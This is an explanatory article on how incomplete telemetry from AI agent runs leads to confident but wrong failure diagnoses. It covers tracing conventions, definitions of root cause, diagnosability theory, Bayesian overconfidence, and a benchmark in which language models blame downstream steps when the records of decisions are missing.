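# How Incomplete Records of AI Agents Lead to Confident but Wrong Failure Diagnoses

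## How an agent's run is recorded and diagnosed

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools such as a database or a web browser, and acts on the results over many steps. One pass through a task, from the request to the last action, is a run. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process loan applications. When a run fails, someone has to work out which component was responsible and at which step, which researchers call failure attribution. That person rarely watched the run, so the evidence is whatever the software recorded at the time, which engineers call telemetry.

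*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent's run as a trajectory in which each step has four parts: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes, and the environment's response. Failures are harder to diagnose in agents than in ordinary software. A conventional program often throws an exception where it breaks, but an agent can make a bad decision and carry on, with every later step building on the mistake. A wrong choice at step 7 may not show until step 50.

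Suppose a support agent has to change the delivery address of a customer named Lopez. The company's registry holds two valid references, `lopez-1` and `lopez-2`, for two different people, and the request came from `lopez-1`. At step 2 the agent attaches `lopez-2` to the job. At steps 3 to 5 it does the routine work of reading the address policy, checking the postcode and drafting a confirmation. At step 6 a resolver, the code that looks up the database record for a reference, correctly returns the record for `lopez-2`. At step 7 the update tool writes the new address to that record and reports success. At step 8 a check finds the old address still in the `lopez-1` record, which should have changed, and reports a failure.

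The two customers are fictional, but *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) built the same pattern into test workflows to study diagnosis. In this pattern, a reference that is valid in general but wrong for the task goes unused for several steps, and every component that later handles it works as designed.

### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

Most of the vocabulary for telemetry comes from OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral project that publishes shared formats and software for recording what programs do. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives the usual definitions. A log is a timestamped message from one component. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A span records a single operation, with its name, times and other fields called attributes. A trace links the spans of one request, with a root span that covers the whole request and child spans nested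 beneath it.

In the support case, the metrics would show one more failure in the day's count. The logs would probably record that an update had succeeded, with little to connect it to a particular ticket. Only the trace would show the steps of this run in order, so investigators use it. The primer gives a similar example of unreliability, a shop that is always online but does not always add the black shoes a customer clicked on. The support agent fails in the same way, since every component responds but the wrong person's address changes.

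General-purpose spans have no standard place to record a prompt or a tool call, so two sets of conventions now provide one. OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions define operations such as calling a model and executing a tool, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers invoking an agent. The observability company Arize maintains the other set, OpenInference. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* describes OpenInference as stable and the GenAI conventions as still in development. Arize has an interest in this comparison, but OpenTelemetry's pages also label the GenAI conventions "Development". Arize's product accepts both sets and translates GenAI spans into OpenInference fields before storing them, keeping the originals alongside.

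Arize's *span kinds* lists twelve span kinds in OpenInference. One of them, DECISION, is for calls to specialised models that answer a fixed set of questions with a probability for each answer. Despite its name, it is not for recording an agent's choices in general. An agent's choice of `lopez-2` would be recorded, if at all, in the text of a model's output or in the arguments of a tool call.

### Where information drops out

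Information about the agent's choice of `lopez-2` passes through six stages before an investigator reads it, and it can be lost at any of them.

For a step to appear in the trace, the software must first emit a span for it. Many teams rely on automatic instrumentation, a library that attaches itself to the model client and writes spans without further work. Arize warns that when developers call a model directly, such a library captures the model's request for a tool but not the tool's execution, which happens in the developers' own code. The trace may therefore contain the request to attach `lopez-2` but no span for the function that attached it. The resolver at step 6 is plain code that doesn't call a model, so it may leave no record unless somebody wraps it in a span by hand.

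The next step is to select which fields and which runs to keep. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, instrumentation should not capture model instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. With these defaults, the span for the model call at step 2 would typically hold the operation name, provider, model and some token counts. The span for step 7 would show that a tool with a name like `update_customer` ran without an error. The string `lopez-2` would not appear anywhere in the record. A sampling rule may also discard the entire run.

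OpenInference does the opposite by default, recording inputs and outputs unless a developer switches them off. Its configuration guide, also from Arize, specifies a fixed placeholder for hidden content so that a reader can tell it from an empty field. Two companies running the same agent on default settings, but under different conventions, could therefore have very different evidence about the same failure.

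The application sends the data kept after selection to a collecting service, usually in batches. OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*, a reference page for the project's C++ library, lists a default queue limit of 2,048 spans, beyond which the library drops spans. Attributes can also be lost earlier, when a span exceeds its size limits. That loss, at least, can be detected, because OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification requires a count of the dropped attributes to be available for export.

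Storage also limits what gets recorded. A long chat history may exceed what a backend accepts in one attribute, and instrumentation may offer to truncate messages, which may remove the customer reference. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and leaving a pointer to it on the span. This is sensible, but the pointer can break, and as of April 2026 the conventions had only a to-do note in place of a common format for such pointers.

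Arize's trace list fills its input and output columns from the root span alone. If the root span lacks those fields, the columns are blank even when the child spans contain the data, so an investigator skimming the list could easily conclude that the content was never recorded.

Even if the data survives all of this, a reader can still misinterpret it. `lopez-2` is a real reference, step 2 completed without an error, and nothing in its span looks odd. A reader can see the mistake only by comparing the original ticket with the registry. Huo and colleagues put the text of a long run at over one hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of it irrelevant to any given failure. A reader who is short of time will start with step 8, which has an error status.

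Many of these losses look alike to an investigator. An argument may be missing because no code emitted it, a setting excluded it, a full queue or a size limit removed it, or the screen does not show it. Placeholders and drop counts distinguish a few of these cases. In the rest, an investigator can easily take a blank to mean that nothing happened.

### Did it fail, how, and where did it start?

Zhu and Pu split the question of what went wrong with a run into three tasks. Detection is deciding whether a fault occurred, classification is deciding its type, and localization is naming the component and the step where it began. They also score whether a diagnostician recognises when the visible evidence is not enough to locate the fault.

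In the support case, detection requires only the error status at step 8. For classification, Zhu and Pu sort their faults into wrong references and stale ones. To tell which this was, an investigator would want to know whether `lopez-2` had ever been the right reference for this customer, perhaps before someone reorganised the registry. Localization requires the ticket, the registry and the choice made at step 2. A monitoring system that flags every failed run may therefore be of little use for finding causes. Zhu and Pu found that models could detect nearly every failure but locate almost no origins from the same records.

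The origin is the step that introduced the fault, and a symptom is a later step where its effect becomes visible. Zhu and Pu label the points from origin to symptom more finely, and their labels apply to the support case as follows.

| Step | Event | Status | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agent attaches `lopez-2` to the job | success | origin |
| 6 | Resolver turns `lopez-2` into a customer record | success | activation, and first visible deviation |
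| 7 | Update tool writes the address to that record | success | symptom |
| 8 | Check finds the intended record unchanged | failure | terminal |

Activation is the point where a component first uses the dormant reference. In this run, it is also the first visible deviation, because the resolver's result is the first thing that points to the wrong person's record. An incident report stating that the update tool wrote to the wrong customer would accurately describe step 7, but engineers who took that as the cause of the failure would try to repair a tool that works.

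### What counts as the root cause

Even with enough data, the origin of a failure can be unclear when a run contains several mistakes or a component meant to catch them, and researchers define the origin differently.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it by asking what would have happened otherwise. Their dataset, Who&When, consists of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $(i,t)$ be a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$. Replace that mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, adjust the later ones, and call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if $Z(\tau) = 1$ and $Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$, meaning that the correction turns failure into success. A run may contain several decisive mistakes. If $C(\tau)$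 is the set of them, the root cause is the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

Zhang and colleagues have the later steps adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would also repair later mistakes unrelated to the one under test, so a harmless early slip could count as decisive. I suspect few readers would apply the formula that way, but it does not rule this out.

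In practice, the labels come from human judgement. Three experts read the logs without rerunning anything, spending about 84 hours in total. They marked 15 to 30 percent of their own annotations as uncertain and settled those by discussion.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment when the run was past saving. In their benchmark, TraceElephant, which contains 220 failed runs, the failure step is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails:

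$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ ends in failure}\,\}$$

On its own, this criterion would often pick out a step very late in a run, because a language model's output varies and a lucky recovery is nearly always possible until an action becomes irreversible. Chen and colleagues therefore add that if a later component has the job of catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that component fails to catch it. Their annotators, working independently at first, reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step.

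The two definitions can disagree even when a run is perfectly recorded. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that states a hallucinated fact, one the model made up, at step $t$, and a verifier that should catch the error at step $t+2$ but doesn't. Suppose the fact is a population figure in a report. Under the definition in Who&When, the failure belongs to the agent that wrote the figure at step $t$, because correcting it there would have made the report correct and there was no earlier mistake. Under TraceElephant's definition, the failure belongs to the verifier at step $t+2$, because the run was still recoverable at step $t$. A team could respond to the first diagnosis by giving the writing agent better sources and to the second by fixing the verifier, and it might be sensible to do both. Because the right answers differ, a diagnostic method's accuracy on one benchmark does not carry over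 directly to the other.

In their experiments, Zhu and Pu insert the fault themselves, and the program that inserts it logs the component and the step, so no annotator has to judge where the failure began. This method works only for deliberately created failures, because no such log exists after a real incident.

An experimenter who had planted `lopez-2` in the support agent's run would attribute the failure to step 2. Zhang and colleagues' test gives the same answer, because attaching `lopez-1` instead would have put the address in the right place. Under the recoverability definition, the answer depends on how the company built the system. If no component was responsible for comparing the customer with the ticket, the answer is step 2. If the resolver was supposed to make that comparison, the answer is step 6. If the agent was supposed to undo a bad update after a failed check, the last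 chance to recover came after step 8, when the run ended without a rollback. Even a trace with every field intact might not show which component was responsible for each task.

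## When a record can single out one cause

Even if the company behind the support agent has defined the origin so that every failed run has one correct answer, an investigator can find that answer only if the telemetry kept enough information. If two different faults would have left the same record, nobody can tell from that record which one occurred.

### Equal records, different origins

Let $R$ be the set of runs that could have happened, $\omega(r)$ the origin of the fault in run $r$, and $g(r)$ the record that the run leaves. The function $g$ covers everything between the run and the reader, including instrumentation, privacy settings and dropped spans. The record identifies the origin if

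$$g(r) = g(r') \;\Rightarrow\; \omega(r) = \omega(r') \quad \text{for all } r, r' \in R$$

A record can single out one cause when no two possible runs have the same record but different origins. Zhu and Pu build test cases that violate this condition, so that no single answer is justified. They keep a pair of runs only if the planted origins differ and the complete text a language model would receive, including the instructions and the list of candidate steps, is byte-for-byte identical for both runs.

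The address change can supply such a pair. Suppose the workflow has a step 1 in which an intake component reads the ticket and passes a customer reference to the agent, and tests have already cleared the resolver and the update tool. Two explanations remain. Either intake passed on `lopez-2` by mistake and the agent used it, so the failure originated in step 1, or intake passed on `lopez-1` and the agent attached `lopez-2`, so it originated in step 2. By default, OpenTelemetry records neither reference, so the investigator sees the same operations and the same failed check in both cases.

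A difference between two records helps identify the cause of a failure only if it depends on where the failure originated. Real traces always differ in their timestamps and identifiers, but those differences don't help, because the condition covers runs that could have happened, and intake could have made its mistake in a run with exactly these timestamps.

A record that leaves the step open may still settle a coarser question. In both versions the wrong reference entered the job before the resolver ran. An investigator can report that much and abstain on the rest, and it may be enough to decide where to add a check. (Language models asked to diagnose such cases often name a single step regardless.)

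### The best possible accuracy

When the condition fails, an investigator can still guess, and there is a ceiling on how well any guess can do. A diagnostic method is a rule $d$ that names an origin $d(x)$ for each record $x$. Its accuracy is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_x P(\omega = d(x),\, g = x) \;\le\; \sum_x \max_o P(\omega = o,\, g = x)$$

Each term is a joint probability, the share of all failures that have a given origin and also leave record $x$. For any one record, the best rule names the origin with the largest joint probability. A rule that always does this reaches the ceiling, which is the sum of those largest values over all records. The ceiling is the same for an engineer and any language model if they have only the record and the same background knowledge.

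Suppose the agent causes 70% of these address failures and intake causes 30%. If both faults leave the same record, the joint probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the best possible accuracy is 0.7. An investigator reaches that accuracy by blaming the agent every time. This rule is wrong about every failure that intake caused, so a team that followed it would never fix intake. Blaming each component in proportion to its share of the failures is less accurate, at $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

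If the telemetry keeps the reference that intake passed on, the two faults leave different records and the ceiling rises to $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$. If it keeps that reference in a random half of runs, the ceiling is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$.

Most clues are weaker than that. For example, intake might log a parsing warning in 60% of the runs where intake is at fault and 10% of the runs where the agent is.

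| Record | Agent at fault | Intake at fault | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| No warning | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The ceiling on accuracy is now 0.81. But if the warning appears in 40% of intake's failures and 20% of the agent's, the larger values are 0.14 and 0.56, which add up to 0.7 again. The agent remains the better guess with or without a warning, so the warning doesn't improve accuracy. It does lower the probability that the agent was at fault from 70% to 54%, which a report that gives only a name would leave out.

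The 70% has to come from outside the record, for example from failures that engineers reproduced under controlled conditions. If the company got the figure by counting its own earlier diagnoses, and made those from the same uninformative record, the figure is only a tally of its guesses. Zhu and Pu avoid this problem by planting the two origins of each pair equally often, so when a pair's records match, diagnoses can be right at most 50% of the time on average.

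### Diagnosability

Control engineers studied this problem long before language models. In *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995), Meera Sampath and colleagues considered systems that move from state to state through distinct events, such as a valve opening. Sensors record some of these events but not the fault itself, which the engineer has to infer. Such a system is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after any fault, the recorded sequence becomes one that no fault-free run could have produced.

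Cassez and Tripakis, in *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, write the definition in a form close to the condition above. Let $\Sigma_o$ be the set of events that the sensors report, and let $\pi_{\Sigma_o}$ erase all other events from a run. Let $\text{Faulty}_{\ge k}$ be the runs that continue for at least $k$ events after the fault. The system is diagnosable if there is some $k$ for which

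$$\pi_{\Sigma_o}(\text{Faulty}_{\ge k}) \,\cap\, \pi_{\Sigma_o}(\text{NonFaulty}) = \varnothing$$

The number $k$ is included because a live monitor can wait for more evidence, whereas someone investigating afterwards has only what the run left behind. To tell several possible origins apart, an engineer can define a fault event for each and test them one at a time.

One of their examples has three kinds of run and fits the support desk well. Let $f$ be the agent choosing the wrong customer, $a$ an address change and $b$ the reversal of a change. An ordinary run contains either a change or the reversal of an older change. In a faulty run, the agent chooses the wrong customer, makes the change and later has to reverse it.

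| Run | Events | Record if only $a$ is logged | Record if only $b$ is logged | Record if both are logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | $a$ | $a$ | empty | $a$ |
| Ordinary reversal | $b$ | empty | $b$ | $b$ |
| Faulty | $f, a, b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a, b$ |

A company that logs only address changes cannot tell the faulty run from an ordinary change, no matter how long it waits. If it also logs reversals, a change followed by a reversal can only mean a fault, and the system is diagnosable with $k = 2$. Logging only reversals would be as useless as logging only changes, so a team that starts with an empty log and tries candidate events one at a time could easily reject both.

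Cassez and Tripakis also consider logs that record that an event occurred but not which kind it was. Such a log is enough in this example because only a faulty run contains two events. It would not be enough if ordinary runs contained a reversal followed by a change. Both kinds of run would then contain two events, so the log would have to record the kind and order of the events.

For a system with a known model, a computer can check diagnosability quickly, in time that grows with the square of the model's size. It runs two copies of the model side by side, one in which the fault can occur and one in which it cannot, and requires them to agree on every logged event. If the faulty copy can run forever after the fault while its logged events still match the other copy's, the log does not distinguish a faulty run from a fault-free one.

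Nobody has such a model of an AI agent, because it would need a complete list of what the agent can do, both normally and after a fault, and a language model can choose from an enormous range of actions. An investigator can still prove that a record is insufficient by finding two possible runs with the same record but different origins of failure. A long series of correct diagnoses doesn't prove that a record is sufficient, since the next run may be of a kind that nobody has considered.

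### Finding the smallest sufficient log

Logging costs money and can expose private data, which is a reason to record only the smallest set of events that keeps a system diagnosable. Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* that finding this set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of events grows. Checking any one subset is quick, but thirty candidate events have more than a billion subsets.

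A shorter proof by Cassez and Tripakis makes the difficulty easier to see. They start from a classic hard problem, finding a large group of people who all know one another, and turn each person into an event. For every two people who are strangers, they add a faulty run that contains only the fault and those two events. The normal run contains no events. If an engineer logs neither event of a faulty run, its record is empty, just like the normal run's. A set of events can therefore safely go unlogged exactly when the people they represent all know one another, so whether a team can drop one log depends on which others it has already dropped.

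Teams may not need the smallest set of logged events, however. Logging an extra event never makes a diagnosable system undiagnosable, so an engineer with a model of the system can start with every event logged, remove events one at a time, and put back any whose removal makes the system undiagnosable. This takes one check per event and leaves no event that could still be dropped, although removing them in a different order might have produced a smaller set.

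Finding the smallest set is harder when the exact timing of events matters. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) reports that this version is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) addresses the related task of choosing sensors to control a system, and concludes that there is most likely no fast method for getting close to the best answer. That task can still be written as an integer program, for which general-purpose solvers are available.

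Another way to log less is to change which events the system records during a run. Suppose that ordinary runs contain a reversal and then a change, while faulty ones contain a change and then a reversal. Cassez and Tripakis have the monitor watch only for a change at first and, once it sees one, only for a reversal. If a reversal follows, the fault has occurred. Checking such a plan is still quick, but their method for computing all the plans that work takes doubly exponential time.

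Choosing the sensors that provide the most information in total can still leave an estimate with a large error. *Partial Observation Amplifies Model Mismatch in MAP Estimation via Information-Curvature Margins* (Ito and Wasa, 2026) examines how to estimate the initial state of a physical system from sensors that measure only part of it, using a slightly wrong model of how the system moves. The resulting error is at most $m / \lambda_{\min}$, where $m$ is how strongly the wrong model pushes on the estimate and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the amount of information in the direction that the sensors and prior knowledge cover worst. Suppose one set of sensors gives 100 units of information about one quantity and 0.1 about another, while a second set gives 10 units about each. The first set provides five times as much information in total, but when $m = 1$, the wrong model can move its estimate by up to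 10, compared with 0.1 for the second set. The paper studies numerical estimates, and naming a faulty component is a different task. Still, very detailed logs of the language model would probably not make up for having almost no logs of the code around it.

### When the true cause is not on the list

Every result so far assumes that the set of possible runs includes the one that happened. An investigator who leaves out the true cause can become more and more certain of a false one.

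Suppose a component that nobody logs causes timeouts in 30% of runs. The investigator doesn't know about it and compares two other explanations. Hypothesis A, an overloaded database, predicts timeouts in 25% of runs. Hypothesis B, a slow network link, predicts them in 10%. Both are false. The investigator starts with no preference between them and then finds 15 timeouts in 50 runs. By Bayes' rule, each timeout multiplies the odds in favour of A by $0.25/0.10$, and each run without one multiplies them by $0.75/0.90$:

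$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.10}\right)^{15} \left(\frac{0.75}{0.90}\right)^{35} \approx 1{,}580$$

The odds for A are about 1,580 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which of these two explanations fits better, and the investigator wanted to know more than that. If the list had also included the true cause, with its rate of 30% and an equal prior probability, the same 50 runs would have given that cause a probability of 58% and A 42%.

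More runs make things worse. With 30 timeouts in 100 runs, the odds for A reach about 2.5 million to 1. The reason lies in a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true rate $p$ and a predicted rate $q$ it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This comes to about 0.006 for A and 0.154 for B. Each run adds an average of 0.147, the difference between them, to the logarithm of the odds favoring A, so those odds grow by about 16% per run. They grow because A is less wrong than B, even if both are wrong.

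Statisticians have long known about this behaviour. When a model is correct, the posterior, meaning the probabilities after the data have come in, closes in on the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no hypothesis is true, the posterior still ends up confined to a limited set of hypotheses under certain conditions, but may keep shifting among them if there are several. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much broader class of models that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. More data usually reduce the effect of a bad prior, but Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that they generally cannot repair a wrong model.

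Hypothesis A is at least closer to the truth. When two false hypotheses are equally far from it, chance determines which one the data favor, and that one still looks certain. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) compare the hypotheses that a fair coin lands heads 40% and 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the probability of each hypothesis lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets. After a million tosses, that happens in under 1% of them. Nearly every large dataset overwhelmingly supports one of the two false hypotheses, each about half the time. In the timeout case, the same would happen if the unlogged component caused timeouts in about 16.6% of runs.

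Even when one hypothesis is closer to the truth, the method can still strongly favor the other unless there is a great deal of data. Yang and Zhu write that it "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". When they replaced the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is closer to the truth, the worse hypothesis still received more than 99% support in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses.

An investigator might respond by listing many more causes, which works if the true one is among them. If it isn't, a longer list may do harm, since *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that the chance of some bad hypothesis ranking highest can rise with the size of the model. It cites a case with infinitely many parameters in which the posterior stays on bad hypotheses forever, continually switching between them.

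*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed a brain-imaging study of 25 people listening to speech, which compared models of which of three brain regions received the sound first. The standard calculation gave one region a probability that rounded to 100%. But when Oelrich and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same 25 people, a noticeable share of the samples gave conclusive support to a different region. They found that such overconfidence is more likely when the competing models approximate reality in very different ways, when each has a lot of flexibility that the others don't share, and when the models understate how variable the data are. Incident investigators may often face the first of these conditions, because they choose between explanations as different as a bad model decision and a faulty database.

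Resampling takes little compute and is worth doing, but it only tests whether a verdict is stable, and a false verdict can be stable too. If the investigator repeatedly redrew the 50 runs at random, A would still beat B in about 98% of the samples.

The mistaken assumption can also be about the record itself. An investigator may, for example, believe that the telemetry covers a component when it does not. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) examines a similar mistake. It reconstructs how fast seismic waves travel through the ground, using sensors whose assumed positions are sometimes wrong. When they are wrong, the standard posterior is overconfident near the sensors. An alternative posterior, designed around prediction, almost coincides with the standard one when the positions are right and clearly differs from it when they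 are wrong, so comparing the two can give a warning.

Jewson also reviews a remedy that gives the data less weight by raising their probability under each hypothesis to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, the odds for A after 50 runs fall from 1,580 to 1 to about 40 to 1. But A is still the favourite, and the true cause is still missing from the list of hypotheses.

### Whether more runs will help

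An investigator who is unsure of a cause will often ask for more data. That is the right response when there are too few data, but not when two causes leave the same evidence or when the true cause is missing from the list of candidates. The timeout example can illustrate all three situations. Each timeout count in the table is the average number expected from the true rate.

| Situation | True rate | Comparison | Odds for A after 20 runs | Odds for A after 100 runs |
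|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | 25%, A is true | A (25%) and B (10%) | 6 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Indistinguishable causes | 25%, A is true | A (25%) and another cause with 25% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Missing hypothesis | 30%, neither is true | A (25%) and B (10%) | 19 to 1 | 2.5 million to 1 |

If two causes would produce the same record, that record doesn't change the odds between them. A thousand failed address changes with no customer reference in the trace would still leave a 70% chance that the agent was at fault and a 30% chance that intake was. Only a new kind of evidence, such as the reference that intake passed on, could change those odds.

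A missing hypothesis is harder to notice, because the odds rise just as they would in a successful investigation. In this example they rise faster when A is false than when it is true, since a rate of 30% fits B even less well. The investigator therefore can't use high odds to judge whether the list was complete.

It helps to check A against the data as well as against B. At 50 runs, A predicts 12.5 timeouts, give or take about 3, so the observed 15 reveals no problem. At 1,000 runs, A predicts 250, give or take about 14, and the investigator would see around 300. That should make it clear that something is wrong with A, but the count doesn't show what should replace it. The investigator may well conclude that the database is more overloaded than expected and raise A's predicted rate to 30%. A would then fit the timeout counts, and no number of additional runs could distinguish it from the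 component that nobody logs.

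## Missing decisions and inputs shift blame downstream

The record doesn't show whether intake or the agent chose `lopez-2`. Language models given records like it tend to blame a later step that worked correctly, rather than report both possibilities or guess between them. Zhu and Pu measured how often this happens by keeping a set of failures fixed and changing only what the models could read about them.

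### How the test failures work

Each test run is a scripted workflow that must update one record in a ticket, document or order system and then check the result. Nine kinds of component take part, including planning, memory, retrieval and delegation. Every task has a correct record and an alternate one, and a registry lists a valid reference to each. To create a fault, a program replaces the correct record's reference with the alternate's at one chosen component. The run then fails in the same way as the support case.

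The swap takes six forms. Four produce a wrong reference, such as an alias that belongs to another record, and two produce a stale one, such as a token left over from an earlier attempt. Zhu and Pu made 108 pairs of faulty runs. The two runs in a pair have the same task, workflow, registry, symptom and final error, but a different component introduces the bad reference in each. Another 96 runs have no fault, which brings the total to 312 traces. Each of the nine components introduces the fault in 24 of the 216 faulty traces.

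Five models diagnosed the traces: Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received a list of possible components and steps, and had to name one of each or answer that the evidence was insufficient. Malformed answers counted as wrong.

### Detecting a failure without finding its origin

The models received every trace in six versions, which Zhu and Pu call views. The table gives the range of scores across the five models. Detection scores are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses failures or raises false alarms.

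| View | What the model could read | Detection | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answer labels | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content-redacted | Identities, event types, statuses and links, with text and values replaced by a placeholder | 78.9–100% | 0.5% or less |
| Structural | Order of events, their types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| Metadata | Event types, statuses, links, tool names and tool arguments | 99.5–100% | 0.5% or less |
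| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Fields with a direct generic equivalent in OpenTelemetry | 99.5–100% | 0.5% or less |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same generic fields | 99.5–100% | 0.5% or less |

With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the exact origin in 97.2% of the faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7%. Qwen 3.7 Max identified it in only 33.8%, although it detected every failure. These traces are tidier than most real ones because they have a dedicated field for the reference that each component selected, so the high scores probably overstate how well a model could do with a full trace from a real company.

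In the last three views, the models detected failures as well as they did with the full trace, but none found the origin of the failure in more than one run in 216. They named the faulty component correctly 9.7% to 11.1% of the time. Always naming the same component would score 11.1%, because each of the nine is at fault equally often. A team that judged its telemetry by how well it detected failures would have no reason to prefer the full trace.

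The metadata view includes tool arguments, so an investigator can see which record the update tool changed. The investigator also needs to know which component picked that record, and the arguments don't show this.

The names of the two standard-format views can mislead. Zhu and Pu kept only generic fields in both, so the two views contain the same fields. Both standards can record much more, so the near-zero scores don't measure how well either works when a team uses it fully. The scores apply better to a trace from a system with content capture switched off.

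### Removing one kind of field at a time

To find out which fields matter, Zhu and Pu sorted the trace contents into seven groups and removed one group at a time. They used 216 of the 312 traces. Of those 216, 144 were faulty. They replaced each removed value with a placeholder so the models could tell that something was missing. Results for six of the groups are below.

| Group removed | What it contains | Correct origin step |
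|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.3–100% |
| Decisions | The reference a component selected, and what kind of reference it was | 0% |
| Provenance | The registry of references and any retrieved source documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Links | Parent and dependency links between steps, and the sources of memories | 56.2–100% |
| Tools and state | Inputs, outputs, tool arguments and results, memory operations | 81.2–100% |
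| Verifier evidence | The record that should have changed and the one that did | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status | Statuses and error messages | 41.0–100% |

Without the decisions, no model found the origin of any fault, whatever the type of task, form of the fault or component. The models could still classify some of the faults, with scores of 40.0% to 88.1%, but a model would score about 40% by calling every fault a wrong reference. In the support case, a diagnosis like this might correctly identify a wrong customer reference but send engineers to the wrong component.

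Provenance mattered to every model but not equally. The figures below follow from the losses that Zhu and Pu report for each model.

| Model | Full trace | Without provenance | Without decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 40% | 21% | 0% |

In the support case, provenance would include the registry entry showing that `lopez-2` belongs to a different person. Without that entry, a reader can see that the agent chose `lopez-2` but has little reason to think the choice was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol often identified the mistake from the rest of the trace, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly ever did, so a team could get very different diagnoses from the same incomplete log after changing the model that reads it.

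The seventh group is identity, which covers the names and roles of components, event types and tool names. Without it, a log may show that something selected `lopez-2` but not what selected it, which is little help in finding the origin of a failure. Zhu and Pu tested the value of identity with a much smaller record that held only decisions, provenance, verifier evidence and identity. The models found 86.1% to 100% of origins from these four groups, but 5.6% to 61.8% when identity was missing too.

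They also tried the reverse, a record with only the tool and state data, the verifier evidence and the final status. All five models scored zero with this record, which is roughly what a company would have if it logged only what its tools did and whether its checks passed.

More detail sometimes made the diagnosis worse. Four of the five models did as well or better without the tool and state data, and Qwen's accuracy rose from 40% to at least 81%. Much of that data describes what happened after the fault and may have drawn the models' attention to later steps. This result doesn't justify deleting the data, since in many real failures the fault lies in a tool. But showing the reader less of a long trace may improve a weak diagnosis.

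Zhu and Pu repeated the test on 216 new traces from the same generator. Accuracy with the full trace changed by at most 4.9 percentage points, and the two results of zero stayed at zero. When they ran a smaller set of cases three times, accuracy without decisions stayed between 0% and 2.1%. The result is therefore stable for the only kind of fault in both sets, a bad reference that goes unused for several steps.

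### Why a score of zero is worse than a guess

Part of the result follows from the study's design, which asks models to find a bad decision in records that omit decisions. Zhu and Pu checked that the two runs in each of the 108 pairs have identical text once the decisions are removed, so no fixed rule can score above 50%.

The design doesn't explain the fall from 50% to zero. A model that always named the same one of the two real origins would have scored 50%, and one that picked steps at random would sometimes have been right. The models scored zero because they nearly always made the same mistake. Of the 720 diagnoses they made without seeing the decisions, 98.1% named the activation, the point where the resolver first used the bad reference.

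The table shows which step the models blamed most often as the record lost different kinds of information.

| What the models could read | Step they named most often | Share of answers | Equivalent in the support case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace without provenance | Activation | 66.7% | Resolver, step 6 |
| Full trace without decisions | Activation | 98.1% | Resolver, step 6 |
| Metadata view | Symptom | 97.9% | Update tool, step 7 |
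| OpenTelemetry-compatible view | Symptom | 99.0% | Update tool, step 7 |
| OpenInference-compatible view | Symptom | 98.7% | Update tool, step 7 |
| Structural view | Terminal | 38.9% | Final check, step 8 |

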